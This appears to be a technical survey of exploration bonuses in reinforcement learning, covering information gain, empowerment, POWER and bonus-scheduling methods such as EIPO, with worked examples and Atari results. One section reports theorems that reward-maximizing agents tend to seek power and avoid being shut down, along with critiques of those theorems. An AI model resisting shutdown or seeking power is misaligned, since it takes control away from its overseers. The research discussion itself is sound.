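To compare two policies, the researchers say that policy A's evidence dominates policy B's if some procedure can turn A's history into an imitation of B's. The procedure may use random numbers and wait for more of A's history, but it must work without information about which environment the agent is in. In every possible environment, the imitation's probabilities must be as close as required to those of B's real history. The dominance is strict if no such procedure can turn B's history into an imitation of A's.

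If A's evidence can imitate B's, an agent with A's evidence can do essentially as well as one with B's in any later decision that depends on which environment is the real one.

Inspection strictly dominates play. An inspecting agent can imitate the display by drawing random colours according to the known rule, and it can copy the alarm signal from its own history. A playing agent can't imitate the inspection result, because however long it has gone without hearing the alarm, the alarm may still come later or may never come. Its history looks the same in both cases, so any procedure for guessing the result must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

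Three familiar kinds of bonus nevertheless make the agent choose play:

- The count-based bonus depends on how often the agent has seen each of four possible observations. After inspection nearly every observation is the same blank, whereas the display keeps producing different ones. Over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy with the highest total skips inspection.
- The surprise bonus averages 2 bits for the first observation in either mode. After that, the active display adds 1 bit every second step from its random colours, and the dark display adds nothing. This makes play better at every discount factor between 0 and 1.
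- Empowerment is 1 bit whenever the agent can change the digit on the display. Inspection ends that influence permanently.

Only the surprise result is an example of the noisy-TV problem. In the empowerment result, the agent actually controls the digit, chooses to keep that control, and never learns the one fact it can learn only at the start.

### Which information rewards choose inspection

Information gain favours inspection at every discount factor below 1, because discounting gives more weight to what is learned sooner. In Viteri and colleagues' example, the agent initially gives the alarm an even chance of never ringing, and each further step of delay is half as likely as the one before, so there are 2 bits to learn in total. An agent that inspects gets 1 bit immediately and the other over time from the alarm signal, whereas an agent that plays gets both gradually.

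Without discounting, the preference disappears. Both policies eventually earn 2 bits, because a playing agent that hears nothing becomes ever more confident that the alarm won't ring. Its average uncertainty approaches zero, even though at any finite time it can't rule out a later alarm. Those late alarms have almost no weight in an average over beliefs, but dominance requires the imitation to work for each of them.

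The problem arises because there are infinitely many possible delays. If there are finitely many possible environments and the agent initially gives each a positive probability, Viteri and colleagues prove that a policy that strictly dominates another always has higher total undiscounted information gain. The proof doesn't require that any policy can identify the true environment. The result extends to some infinite sets of environments under stronger conditions, but not to the alarm. It also doesn't hold for discounted totals in general, since an agent that discounts heavily may prefer one bit now to two bits later.

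The measure of belief change also matters. In another example, there are 16 equally likely environments, labelled by four unknown bits. One policy reveals all four bits at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. Information gain gives 4 bits for the first policy and 3 for the second. If the bonus is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, the first policy receives 1.875 and the second receives 3, or 1 for each bit revealed. This bonus is larger for the policy that learns less because it measures the total distance the agent's beliefs move along the way.

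Information gain avoids this because, as Sun and colleagues prove, the expected gains from successive observations add up to the expected gain from all of them together. The actual gains don't always add up this way. In their simulation of 1,000 draws from a three-way lottery, the sum of the gains after each draw kept rising, while the distance between the current belief and the original one rose and fell. This happens because some observations undo the effect of earlier ones, and the agent receives a bonus for both changes.

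### Information the task doesn't need

Even an ideal measure of learning does not account for whether the information is useful for the task. Inspecting the alarm provides evidence that is at least as good for every possible decision, but the task may not include any of the decisions that this evidence would improve. If the task rewards the agent for using the display, the agent loses its source of reward by inspecting, even though it learns something true.

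*Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) gives an example with three slot-machine arms whose average rewards are 0.6, 0.5 and −1. All three are equally noisy, so arms that have been pulled equally often offer the same information per pull. An agent that maximizes information gain therefore keeps pulling the third arm, although a few pulls are enough to show that it is the worst. If the agent divides 3,000 pulls equally, its 1,000 pulls of the third arm earn on average 1,600 less than the same number of pulls of the best arm. It would be more useful to learn which of the first two arms is better, but a fixed bonus per bit of information gives that no extra weight.

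Exploration potential, Leike's alternative, measures what the agent has left to learn in units of reward. For each environment M that the agent considers possible, let π_M be the policy that would be best there. Compare the return V_M(π_M) that this policy would earn in M with the agent's current estimate V̂(π_M) of what it would earn. Exploration potential is the average difference:

EP(h) = Σ_M p(M|h) | V_M(π_M) − V̂(π_M) |

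In the ten-step example, the agent's estimate for the unknown arm was 5. If the arm is good, the best policy is to pull it for a return of 10, so the estimate is wrong by 5. If the arm is bad, the best policy is to pull the safe arm, whose return the agent already knows, so the error is 0. The two cases are equally likely, so the average error is 2.5, and a test that reveals the arm reduces it to 0. The same calculation for arms with lower returns gives the other rows below.

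| Reward per step if the arm is good | Information from the test | Value of the information | Exploration potential before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 1 bit | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

A bonus of 2 per bit is right in the first row and far too large in the other two. Exploration potential correctly falls to zero when the test can't affect the choice, but it differs from the value of information. In the second row it is more than six times too large because it measures the error in the agent's estimate for the best policy rather than how much the agent would gain by correcting that error.

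Exploration potential does show whether the agent has explored enough. Leike proves that if it falls to zero, an agent that then follows its own estimates will come to act optimally, provided those estimates become accurate for whatever policy it follows. Conversely, if each environment has a clearly unique best policy, any agent that comes to act optimally in every environment it considers possible must bring exploration potential to zero. The agent can reach zero exploration potential and act optimally without knowing the environment completely. Information gain about which policy is best has the same property, but it is measured in bits, so the designer would still have to decide how much reward to give per bit.

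Leike tested an agent that always chose the action expected to reduce exploration potential most. On a bandit problem with four arms, which gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, the agent had lost less reward after 10,000 steps than UCB1, a standard optimistic method. It had lost more than Thompson sampling, which draws one environment at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were real. Leike warns that the strategy is generally not good at earning reward in more complex problems such as MDPs, where actions also change the agent's situation. Computing exploration potential in those problems requires the best policy for every environment the agent considers possible, so Leike suggests estimating exploration potential from a few randomly generated environments.

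## Empowerment and the value of keeping options open

Empowerment is a bonus for being somewhere the agent's actions make a difference. An agent can know everything about its environment and still be badly placed to use that knowledge, for instance at the bottom of a pit it can't climb out of.

Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's actions as a message that it sends to its own sensors. Starting in state s, the agent performs a sequence of n actions, A, and then makes an observation, S′. Its empowerment is

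Emp(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S′)

The mutual information I(A; S′) is the number of bits that the observation reveals, on average, about which actions the agent took. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the sequence at random, so empowerment measures what the agent could do from s, whatever it actually does. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the mutual information into two terms:

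I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

The first term is large when the agent can bring about many different outcomes, and the second is small when each sequence of actions has a predictable outcome.

Suppose a room has eight cells, and the agent can reach any of them in n moves. If it picks each cell equally often, the outcome has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The moves always work, so the second term is 0 and the empowerment is 3 bits. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can reach. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) notes that an agent that maximizes empowerment therefore heads for the state from which it can reach the most future states.

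Noise lowers empowerment. If an icy floor sends the agent to a random cell half the time, whatever it does, the room's empowerment falls from 3 bits to about 0.78. If this happens every time, empowerment is 0.

Rewarding empowerment makes the noisy television much less attractive. Static that the agent can't affect gives 0 bits of empowerment, and a single button that brings up a random picture gives at most 1 bit, because the agent controls only whether to press it. But a remote control that selects any of ten channels gives log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. That is more than the room gives, and it stays the same even after the agent has seen every channel a thousand times.

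Empowerment measures only the influence that an agent can perceive, whether or not that influence is useful. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a creature that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash it can see. If evolution selected for empowerment, the creature would keep both its eyes and the flash, even if the flash had no other use.

### The variational approximation

Exact empowerment takes a lot of computation, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out. With four possible moves at each of ten steps, there are more than a million action sequences, and the agent needs to know where each one leads.

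Mohamed and Rezende avoid this calculation in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015). They use the fact that mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the uncertainty about the actions before the observation minus the uncertainty left afterwards. A neural network q, the decoder, guesses which sequence the agent performed from the states at the start and end. For any decoder,

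I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + E[ log₂ q(A | s, S′) ]

The two sides are equal when the decoder's probabilities are correct. Suppose the agent in the eight-cell room chooses equally often among eight sequences, one for each cell. A perfect decoder gives the right sequence a probability of 1, so the bound is 3 + 0 = 3 bits. If the decoder gives it a probability of only ½, the bound is 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

Training alternates between improving the decoder's guesses and adjusting how the agent chooses its sequences. The adjustment favours sequences the decoder can tell apart while keeping the choice varied. Both steps need only samples of what the agent did and where it ended up.

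In a place the agent hasn't seen before, the decoder predicts poorly, so the empowerment estimate may be far too low. The bonus can then keep the agent away from the places it should explore.

This method measures open-loop empowerment, in which the agent commits to the whole sequence of actions in advance. An agent that sees the result of each action can correct a slip on the ice, so it may have more control than the open-loop figure suggests. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop measure that accounts for such corrections. Over T steps, this measure is at most T log₂ |A| bits, where |A| is the number of actions available at each step.

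### The case for open options

Klyubin and colleagues argue that many things animals and people pursue keep their options open. Money lets a person do more things, and social status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates. In the board game Othello, strategy improved when players began to value mobility, the number of moves available to them.

They also argue that an animal can't learn from its own death, and that deaths alone give evolution very little guidance. Empowerment falls as the animal's options run out, so it signals danger before the animal dies.

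Keeping options open is most useful to an agent that doesn't yet know its goal. Eight equally likely goals have an entropy of 3 bits, so an agent with less than 3 bits of control can't be sure of reaching whichever one it is given. Even 3 bits doesn't guarantee this, because the eight outcomes the agent can reliably produce may not include all eight goals.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure open options in units of reward instead of bits. They take a probability distribution D over reward functions R and average the best value the agent could achieve under each:

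V*_D(s) = E over R of [ V*_R(s) ]

This average optimal value includes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues correct both problems and call the result POWER:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E over R of [ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. If the agent can only stay where it is forever, its POWER is ½. If it can choose which of two states to stay in forever, its POWER is ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

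### What the theorems prove

Suppose going left leads to one final state and going right leads to either of two others. One of the three states has a reward of 1 and the other two have 0. There are three ways to arrange these rewards, and going right is best in two of them.

Turner and colleagues generalize this argument. Take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. If the options on the right include a relabelled copy of the options on the left, then for every assignment that favours left, swapping the matching states gives one that favours right. So at least half of the assignments that favour either side favour right. The paper proves three results of this kind:

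- A state with more options has at least as much POWER as one with fewer, under most assignments.
- An action that keeps more options open is optimal under most assignments, provided the agent can reach the states on each side only through that side's action.
- An agent that maximizes its average reward per step tends to end up in the larger set of states or cycles where it could stay forever.

The last result implies that such agents tend to avoid being shut down, because a shutdown state has only one future.

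The theorems assume a finite, fully observed MDP and an exactly optimal policy. "Most" here means that every assignment of rewards counts equally, although designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say their results don't prove that advanced AI systems will seek power.

Even under these assumptions, seeking POWER can be a mistake. In one example, going north gives the agent access to three final states and a POWER of ¾. Going north-east gives it access to only two of the three and a POWER of ⅔, but is optimal two-thirds of the time. North is a longer route to the two shared states, so it is optimal only if the third state is the best one.

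These theorems are about agents that maximize task reward alone. When such agents keep their options open, they do so because the options are useful, and their value estimates already include that usefulness. The theorems therefore support the claim that options have instrumental value, but they give no reason to add a bonus for options to an agent that plans well.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that counting assignments of values to states is a poor guide to what a particular agent will do. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, even if most rearrangements of those values would favour staying on.

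Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave, and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that the agent will tend to enter it. Thorstad thinks a sophisticated agent would see that the states are much alike and value them similarly, but then the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do.

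An agent with an empowerment bonus has no such defence. If Dreamland has 1,024 states that the agent's sensors can tell apart, the agent gets a bonus of 10 bits for every step it spends there, even if the states barely differ in anything that matters.

### Two rooms and eight doors

Suppose a reward of 1 will lie behind one of eight doors, each equally likely. The agent must choose a room before learning which door has the reward. Room A gives access to all eight doors but has an entry penalty of 0.6. Room B gives access to four doors and has no penalty. The expected return is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for room A and 4/8 = 0.5 for room B, so the agent should choose B.

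Now add a one-off bonus of 0.2 per bit on entering a room. Room A has 3 bits and room B has 2.

| | Doors | Task value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Room B | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The agent now chooses A and loses 0.1 on average. Its estimate of the task value already included the 0.5 benefit of the four extra doors, and the bonus added another 0.2 for them. Any bonus above 0.1 per bit has the same effect.

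A short-sighted agent that considers only the entry penalty, and not the benefit of the doors, values room A at −0.6 and room B at 0. It needs a bonus of 0.5 per bit to make up the whole difference between the rooms. With only 0.2 per bit, the agent would still choose B if the penalty for entering A were 0.3, although A would then be worth 0.7.

But 0.5 per bit is right only for this pair of rooms. In the table below, the third column is the agent's chance of reaching the one rewarded door. The last column is the best reward the agent can reach, on average, if every door instead has an independent random reward between 0 and 1.

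| Doors within reach | Empowerment | One rewarded door in eight | Random reward behind every door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Each extra bit of empowerment is worth more than the last when only one door has a reward, and less when every door has one, so a fixed bonus per bit can't match either pattern.

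### An agent that refuses to finish

A larger problem arises when the agent receives the bonus at every step. Suppose the agent is in the 3-bit room, next to a goal that pays 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, staying in the room forever is worth

3β/(1 − 0.99) = 300β

The value of staying exceeds the reward of 1 for finishing once β passes 1/300 (about 0.0033). The agent then never finishes, because the comparison is the same at every step. At β = 0.01, staying is worth 3, so the agent passes up a reward of 1 that is one move away.

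The options in the room are worth at most 1 in task reward, which the agent gets by reaching the goal. But the agent receives the bonus at every step for having those options, even if it never uses them. The more weight it gives to future rewards, the smaller β needs to be for the accumulated bonus to exceed the reward for reaching the goal. At γ = 0.999, a β above 1/3,000 is enough.

Unlike a bonus based on visit counts, empowerment doesn't fade as the agent gets to know the room, because the eight cells remain within reach. The agent can also give up information for the same reason. In the alarm environment, it chose to keep control of a digit and never inspected the alarm. Empowerment also falls whenever the agent enters a more confined place, so it doesn't meet the conditions of some guarantees that a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged.

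### Combining empowerment with curiosity

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested empowerment in a small grid with walls, lava that kills the agent, and ice on which its moves have random results. The agent starts in a corner with a narrow exit between walls and lava, and it receives no task reward. The first tests used a tabular agent, which keeps separate counts for each position and direction it can face. Each agent took 10,000 steps, and the researchers repeated each test five times.

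With empowerment alone, the agent stayed where it started. It never died, but it discovered almost nothing. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right, so its one-step empowerment is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. An ordinary floor cell reaches that maximum once the agent has tried all three actions there. In a cell the agent has never visited, its model treats every outcome of every action as equally likely, so the estimated empowerment is 0 and the bonus gives the agent no reason to leave the cells it knows.

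Information gain alone led to the most thorough exploration, but the agent kept trying to predict the ice and often slid into the lava. Adding the two bonuses together gave a better ratio of discoveries to deaths. The agent still explored most of the grid, but it avoided the ice once it learned that it couldn't control its movements there.

Mantiuk and colleagues then tested Dreamer, an agent that learns its own model of the environment from images. With empowerment alone, it explored the starting corner but never got through the exit. Combining the bonuses helped less than it had for the tabular agent.

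In a further experiment, Dreamer was trained on intrinsic reward alone in four kinds of grid, then tested on task reward alone in new layouts. Novelty and information gain worked better in deterministic environments, and empowerment worked better in random ones. In the deterministic grids, the empowerment agent settled in open areas far from walls. Where obstacles moved at random, it had to keep moving to preserve its options, and so it explored. Combinations of empowerment and information gain generally did at least as well as either bonus alone.

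The advantage over information gain in random environments may come partly from how the researchers measured information gain in Dreamer. They measured how much the agent's description of the new state changed once it saw the observation. Random events keep this change large, so the measure acts like a surprise bonus, and the agent did fixate on randomly moving walls.

*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six intrinsic rewards, including empowerment, across many generated environments. A combination of novelty and information gain was always close to the best at exploring, and also did very well at collecting task reward. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Mantiuk and colleagues. Gruaz and colleagues measured exploration by states discovered, model accuracy and evenness of visits, none of which directly counts harm to the agent. In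 Mantiuk and colleagues' experiments, empowerment helped by keeping the agent out of places where it would lose control, while another bonus gave it a reason to explore.

Neither of Dreamer's two training phases added empowerment to task reward, so these results don't show whether doing so would have made the agent count the value of its options twice or avoid finishing the task. Using empowerment only before the task begins avoids rewarding the agent for putting off the goal, though the agent may still start the task with habits it learned from the bonus.

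## Distraction from an available task reward, and shrinking the bonus

A designer can shrink the bonus during training instead of dropping it when the task begins. Researchers have often chosen β on games where the task reward is very hard to find, and the same β can lower the score in games where the reward is easy to find.

*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested exploration bonuses on 14 Atari games. The bonuses lowered the score in *Q\*bert* because the prediction model used to compute them couldn't adapt quickly to a dramatic change in the game. Nearly every state then earned about the same bonus, so the bonus didn't guide the agent's exploration.

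### Bonuses across the Atari games

Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, kept the learning algorithm the same and changed only the exploration method. They extended the comparison to 60 games in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021).

Every agent used Rainbow, a version of deep Q-learning with several improvements. Four agents added a bonus to the task reward: ICM, RND, or a pseudo-count from either a simple density model (CTS) or a neural network (PixelCNN). A fifth had no bonus and explored by occasionally taking random actions (ε-greedy). A sixth, NoisyNets, explored by adding noise to the network's weights. Each agent trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, and the researchers tuned each β on *Montezuma's Revenge*, as was customary.

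On that game, RND and both pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points, far above the ε-greedy agent. But on six other games with sparse rewards, the ε-greedy agent did about as well as the other agents, and in *Gravitar* it did clearly better. On four games where exploration is easy, RND and ICM only matched the ε-greedy agent, and CTS did worse than it on all but *Seaquest*.

The scores below, from a quarter of the way through training, show how widely the effect varies. They are not a representative sample of the 60 games.

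| Game | ε-greedy | RND | CTS | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 1,161 |
| *Private Eye* | 128 | 320 | 949 | 12,156 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 951 |
| *Seaquest* | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 3,332 |
| *Chopper Command* | 6,438 | 2,087 | 6,505 | 5,840 |
| *Robotank* | 62.2 | 62.0 | 4.6 | 60.5 |

Taïga and colleagues wrote in 2019 that bonuses were "generally detrimental" in games where exploration is easy. Across the full suite of Atari games, they found that bonuses raised scores in a few games and lowered them by a roughly equal amount in others. Only NoisyNets, which does not change the reward, improved on ε-greedy by a significant margin.

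β may have been too large for easy games, so the researchers tuned CTS and RND again on five other games. The best β for CTS fell to a fifth of its earlier value, while RND's stayed the same. Scores rose on the five games used for tuning, but neither method did better on easy games outside that set. Training for a billion frames didn't help much either. In the hard games most scores levelled off or fell, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* only RND gained.

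Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may make the bonus redundant. Rainbow stores past experience and replays some transitions more often than others, so the agent can learn from a rare event without a bonus to draw it back. This explanation is incomplete, because replay only repeats what the agent has already encountered. It doesn't help the agent reach a reward for the first time, which is the difficulty in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

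The tests also provide little evidence about why a bonus hurt in a particular game. Nobody measured what the agents' value estimates already included, so the losses could come from double counting, noise, or novelty unrelated to the score. The researchers also tested RND's bonus without the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had combined with it. The tests do show that adding a bonus to a strong learner's reward could help or hurt in an unfamiliar game.

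### Fading with familiarity and fading with time

The simplest way to limit the damage is to reduce β on a schedule. Yuan, Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *RLeXplore*, a software library of eight intrinsic rewards, use

β_t = β₀(1 − κ)^t

where κ is the rate of decay. With κ = 0.000001, β halves about every 693,000 steps. Other schedules lower β by equal amounts until it reaches zero or some minimum.

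Lowering the bonus weight β differs from the fading already built into many bonuses. A count-based bonus falls in places the agent has visited and stays high elsewhere, while a falling β lowers the bonus everywhere at once, including in places the agent has never seen. For example, when β falls from 1 to 0.1, a 1/√N bonus on a first visit (N = 1) shrinks from 1 to 0.1, and a television's constant bonus of 0.5 shrinks to 0.05.

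| Place | βr_I at β = 1 | βr_I at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Room visited 10,000 times | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Room visited once | 1 | 0.1 |
| Television | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Only the fall in β reduces the bonus from the television, and the same is true of the empowerment bonus. But this fall also cuts the bonus for the new room by nine-tenths, even though the agent knows no more about the room than before.

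Shrinking β also leaves the ratios between the bonuses unchanged. If the agent hasn't yet found any task reward, and there is no penalty for moving, then the best policy for the sum of task reward and bonus is the same at β = 0.1 as at β = 1, so the television distracts the agent just as much. Shrinking β starts to help once the agent has found a task reward to weigh against the bonus.

### Two ways to mistime the schedule

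Yuan and colleagues want an agent in a sparse-reward task to pursue intrinsic reward until it discovers the task reward, and then to pursue the task reward alone. A schedule set in advance can't time that switch, because the designer doesn't know when the agent will discover the task reward.

The bonus may fade too early. Suppose an agent finds the goal in 1% of episodes with a bonus and in 0.01% without one. If the bonus stops after 100 episodes, there is a 37% chance that the agent hasn't yet found the goal, in which case it needs another 10,000 episodes on average. Keeping the bonus for 500 episodes cuts that chance to 0.7%. But if the agent finds the goal in the tenth episode, the bonus keeps distorting its choices for 490 more.

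The bonus may also fade too late, after the agent has settled into a biased policy. Suppose a corridor on the left contains a television and a task reward of 0.3. A corridor on the right has a task reward of 1 at the end, ten moves in, which the agent has never reached. The television draws the agent left, where it learns about the 0.3. When β reaches zero, the bonus no longer biases the reward, but the agent's estimates still depend on the biased experience it gathered earlier. They are 0.3 for the left and 0 for the right, so the agent keeps going left.

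Random actions may not fix this. If the agent picks one of four moves at random 1% of the time and otherwise heads back left, the chance of ten correct random moves in a row is about 1 in 10²⁶. Methods that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO, have a similar difficulty, because a policy that chooses the left 99.9% of the time tries the right only once in a thousand choices.

Switching the bonus off at the first task reward, instead of at a fixed time, doesn't avoid the problem, because the first reward in this example is the 0.3.

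### A coefficient that reaches zero

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) proposed policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which reduces the coefficient to zero and never mixes the extra reward into the estimate of task return. They designed it for advice from a person or another program, given as an extra reward of any form. PIES could also be used with an exploration bonus, though they didn't test one.

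The agent learns two sets of action values, Q̂_E from the task reward alone and Q̂_I from the extra reward alone. It combines them only when it chooses an action, taking the one with the highest

Q̂_E(s, a) + ξ Q̂_I(s, a)

The weight ξ has the same role as β. It is 1 in the first episode and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0.

Suppose the agent already knows that the direct route earns 1 and a detour earns 0.6, and the advice is worth 1 for the detour and 0 for the direct route. The agent takes the detour while 0.6 + ξ exceeds 1, so it stops once ξ falls to 0.4. With C = 50, it takes the detour for 30 episodes and loses 12 units of task reward. With C = 5, it does so for 3 episodes and loses 1.2 units. The larger C would have been better if the advice had been good.

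PIES guarantees that the agent eventually reaches the best policy for the task, however bad the advice, because ξ is 0 after a finite number of episodes. From then on the agent is an ordinary learner and converges under the usual conditions. As before, nothing limits how long this takes or how much reward the agent loses on the way.

Plain Q-learning on r_E + βr_I has the same guarantee if β reaches zero after finitely many steps, because Q-learning converges from any starting estimates. With PIES, Q̂_E also contains no leftover bonuses for the agent to unlearn. The advice may still affect Q̂_E, since Behboudian and colleagues used Sarsa, a learning rule that estimates the return of the policy the agent is actually following, including its detours.

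The researchers first tested PIES on a two-by-two grid. With advice that rewarded moves away from the goal, the agent still found the best route. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice on that grid, on a 20-by-20 grid, and in balancing a pole on a cart. But on the two-by-two grid, they chose C to suit the quality of the advice, using 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good. A designer who knew the quality of the advice well enough to do this in a new task would have little need for the guarantee.

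*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also argues that a fixed schedule can waste samples on bad advice and give good advice too little time. A schedule can instead respond to the agent's progress, but Bahrpeyma's survey of such methods, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the relationship between the speed of adaptation and the stability of learning as still unresolved.

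### The task return as a constraint

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, replace the schedule with a condition on the result. Write J_E(π) for the expected task return of a policy π, and J_E+I(π) for its expected return when the reward is r_E + βr_I. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), aims to

maximize J_E+I(π) subject to J_E(π) = max over π′ of J_E(π′)

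The agent may collect bonuses only if it earns as much task reward as the best task-only policy. In the ten-step example with a test that subtracts 3 from the task reward, the agent earns 5 by testing and 6 by declining, so the constraint rules out testing, however large the bonus. If both plans earned 6, the agent would choose the one with the larger bonus.

Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as the standard. Call this π_E, and call the policy that also receives the bonus π_M, for mixed. A multiplier α, which is never negative, turns the constraint into a change of weights. The mixed policy maximizes the return from

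(1 + α) r_E + β r_I

Dividing by 1 + α gives an equivalent bonus coefficient of β/(1 + α), which is β at α = 0 and β/10 at α = 9.

After a round of training, the program updates the multiplier by

α ← α − η (J_E(π_M) − J_E(π_E))

where η is a step size. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, α rises and the bonus loses weight. If it earns more, α falls.

The planner's duplicate bonus of 2 leads it to run the test with a penalty of 3. It then earns a task return of 5, while the task-only policy earns 6. The difference is −1, so with η = 0.1 each update raises α by 0.1. The planner stops testing once 2/(1 + α) falls below 1, which takes about ten updates. When the fixed-belief agent has a test with a penalty of 1, the bonus leads it to test and earn 7, while the task-only policy earns 6. The difference is +1, so the update doesn't shrink the bonus. The update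 treats the two cases differently because it depends on how the bonus changes task return.

The program trains the two policies in alternation:

1. The mixed policy acts, and the program uses the resulting data to improve the task-only policy.
2. When the objective for that stage stops improving, the roles change. The task-only policy acts, and its data trains the mixed policy.
3. When that stage also stops improving, the program updates α and returns to the first stage.

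In the first stage, the task-only policy π_E learns from whatever the mixed policy discovers, so the fixed-belief agent's π_E can also learn to test. The difference then shrinks to zero, and α stops falling.

Learning from another policy's data works only if the two behave similarly, so EIPO limits how far each update can exploit differences between them. They also share most of one neural network, with extra training terms to keep an improvement in one from damaging the other. (Other methods keep the two policies fully separate.)

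The comparison uses only the reward the two policies collect now, so exploration that leads to reward much later first appears as a loss and raises α. If neither policy has found any reward, the true difference is zero and doesn't indicate which way to adjust α. If π_E is stuck on a poor reward, the mixed policy only has to match that reward to satisfy the constraint in practice.

### Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization on Atari

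Chen and colleagues first tried EIPO in a small 2D world. The agent earns a task reward of 1 for each step it spends at a spot near the top. A corridor along the bottom contains dots whose positions change at random each episode, so they keep producing an RND bonus. The agent with an ordinary RND bonus did worse than one with no bonus, and EIPO did better than both. EIPO's α fell during the first half-million steps, levelled off around the time the agent found the task reward, and rose after about a million steps.

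They then trained agents on 61 Atari games with PPO, running each method at least five times per game. Their main measure is the probability that one method scores higher than another across the games, where 0.5 means no consistent advantage.

| Comparison | Probability of a higher score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RND against task reward alone | 0.49 | 0.46–0.52 |
| EIPO against task reward alone | 0.65 | 0.62–0.67 |

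The first row agrees with what Taïga and colleagues found with a different learning algorithm. Across the suite, a constant bonus is about as likely to hurt as to help. EIPO makes the bonus more likely to help, but does not guarantee that it will in any particular game.

Some of that gain could come simply from shrinking the bonus, which a fixed schedule also does. An RND agent whose bonus declined steadily did better than one with a constant bonus, and EIPO scored higher than the declining version with probability 0.59. In most games α rose over training, reducing the bonus's influence as a schedule would, but in some it fell. In *Carnival*, the score jumped near the end of training while α was falling, so a schedule would have reduced the bonus when a larger one seemed to help.

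On a smaller set of games, the researchers also tried several values of β for ordinary RND in each game. No value worked consistently, and EIPO did better than the tuned versions. The best value was hard to predict from the game. *James Bond* is considered easy to explore, yet RND did better there with a large bonus than with a small one.

An average over 61 games could hide losses on the few hard ones. On the games where RND beats the task reward alone, EIPO's mean score relative to PPO's was 436, against 385 for RND. RND with rescaled task rewards, the version EIPO builds on, scored 427. These scores show no sign of a loss, but EIPO's interval, 109 to 875, is too wide to support a stronger conclusion.

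Chen and colleagues also tried ICM in place of RND and found less consistent gains. They suggest that the starting value of α and the step size may need to be chosen to suit the bonus. If so, EIPO replaces one number designers must tune with two, though performance may be less sensitive to them.

### Weighting the bonus by its correlation with task return

EIPO gives the whole environment one coefficient at a time. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, let it vary from state to state, so that an agent can have a strong bonus in one room and a weak one in the next. In their method, ACWI, the reward is

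r = r_E + k β(s) r_I

where k is a fixed overall scale of 0.001. A small neural network computes β(s), which always lies between 0.1 and 2.

To train this network, the program computes the discounted task return G that followed each step in a batch of experience. It then adjusts the network to increase the correlation between the weighted bonus β(s)r_I and G across the batch. This gives the bonus more weight in states that preceded high task returns and less weight elsewhere. A weak penalty pulls every β(s) towards 1.

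Nguyen and Nguyen tested ACWI with ICM's bonus and PPO on five MiniGrid tasks, which are small grid worlds with keys, doors and rooms. They compared it with PPO alone and with five constant values of β, running each method five times. In the four tasks with doors to open, ACWI learned at least as fast as the best constant β and varied less between runs. The best constant β differed between tasks, so it is useful not to have to search for one each time. However, the paper reports only learning curves, without summary figures, and doesn't make clear whether the agents with constant β also used the scale of 0.001. If they didn't, their bonuses were far larger than ACWI's, and the comparison would mostly reflect the size of the bonus rather than the effect of adapting it.

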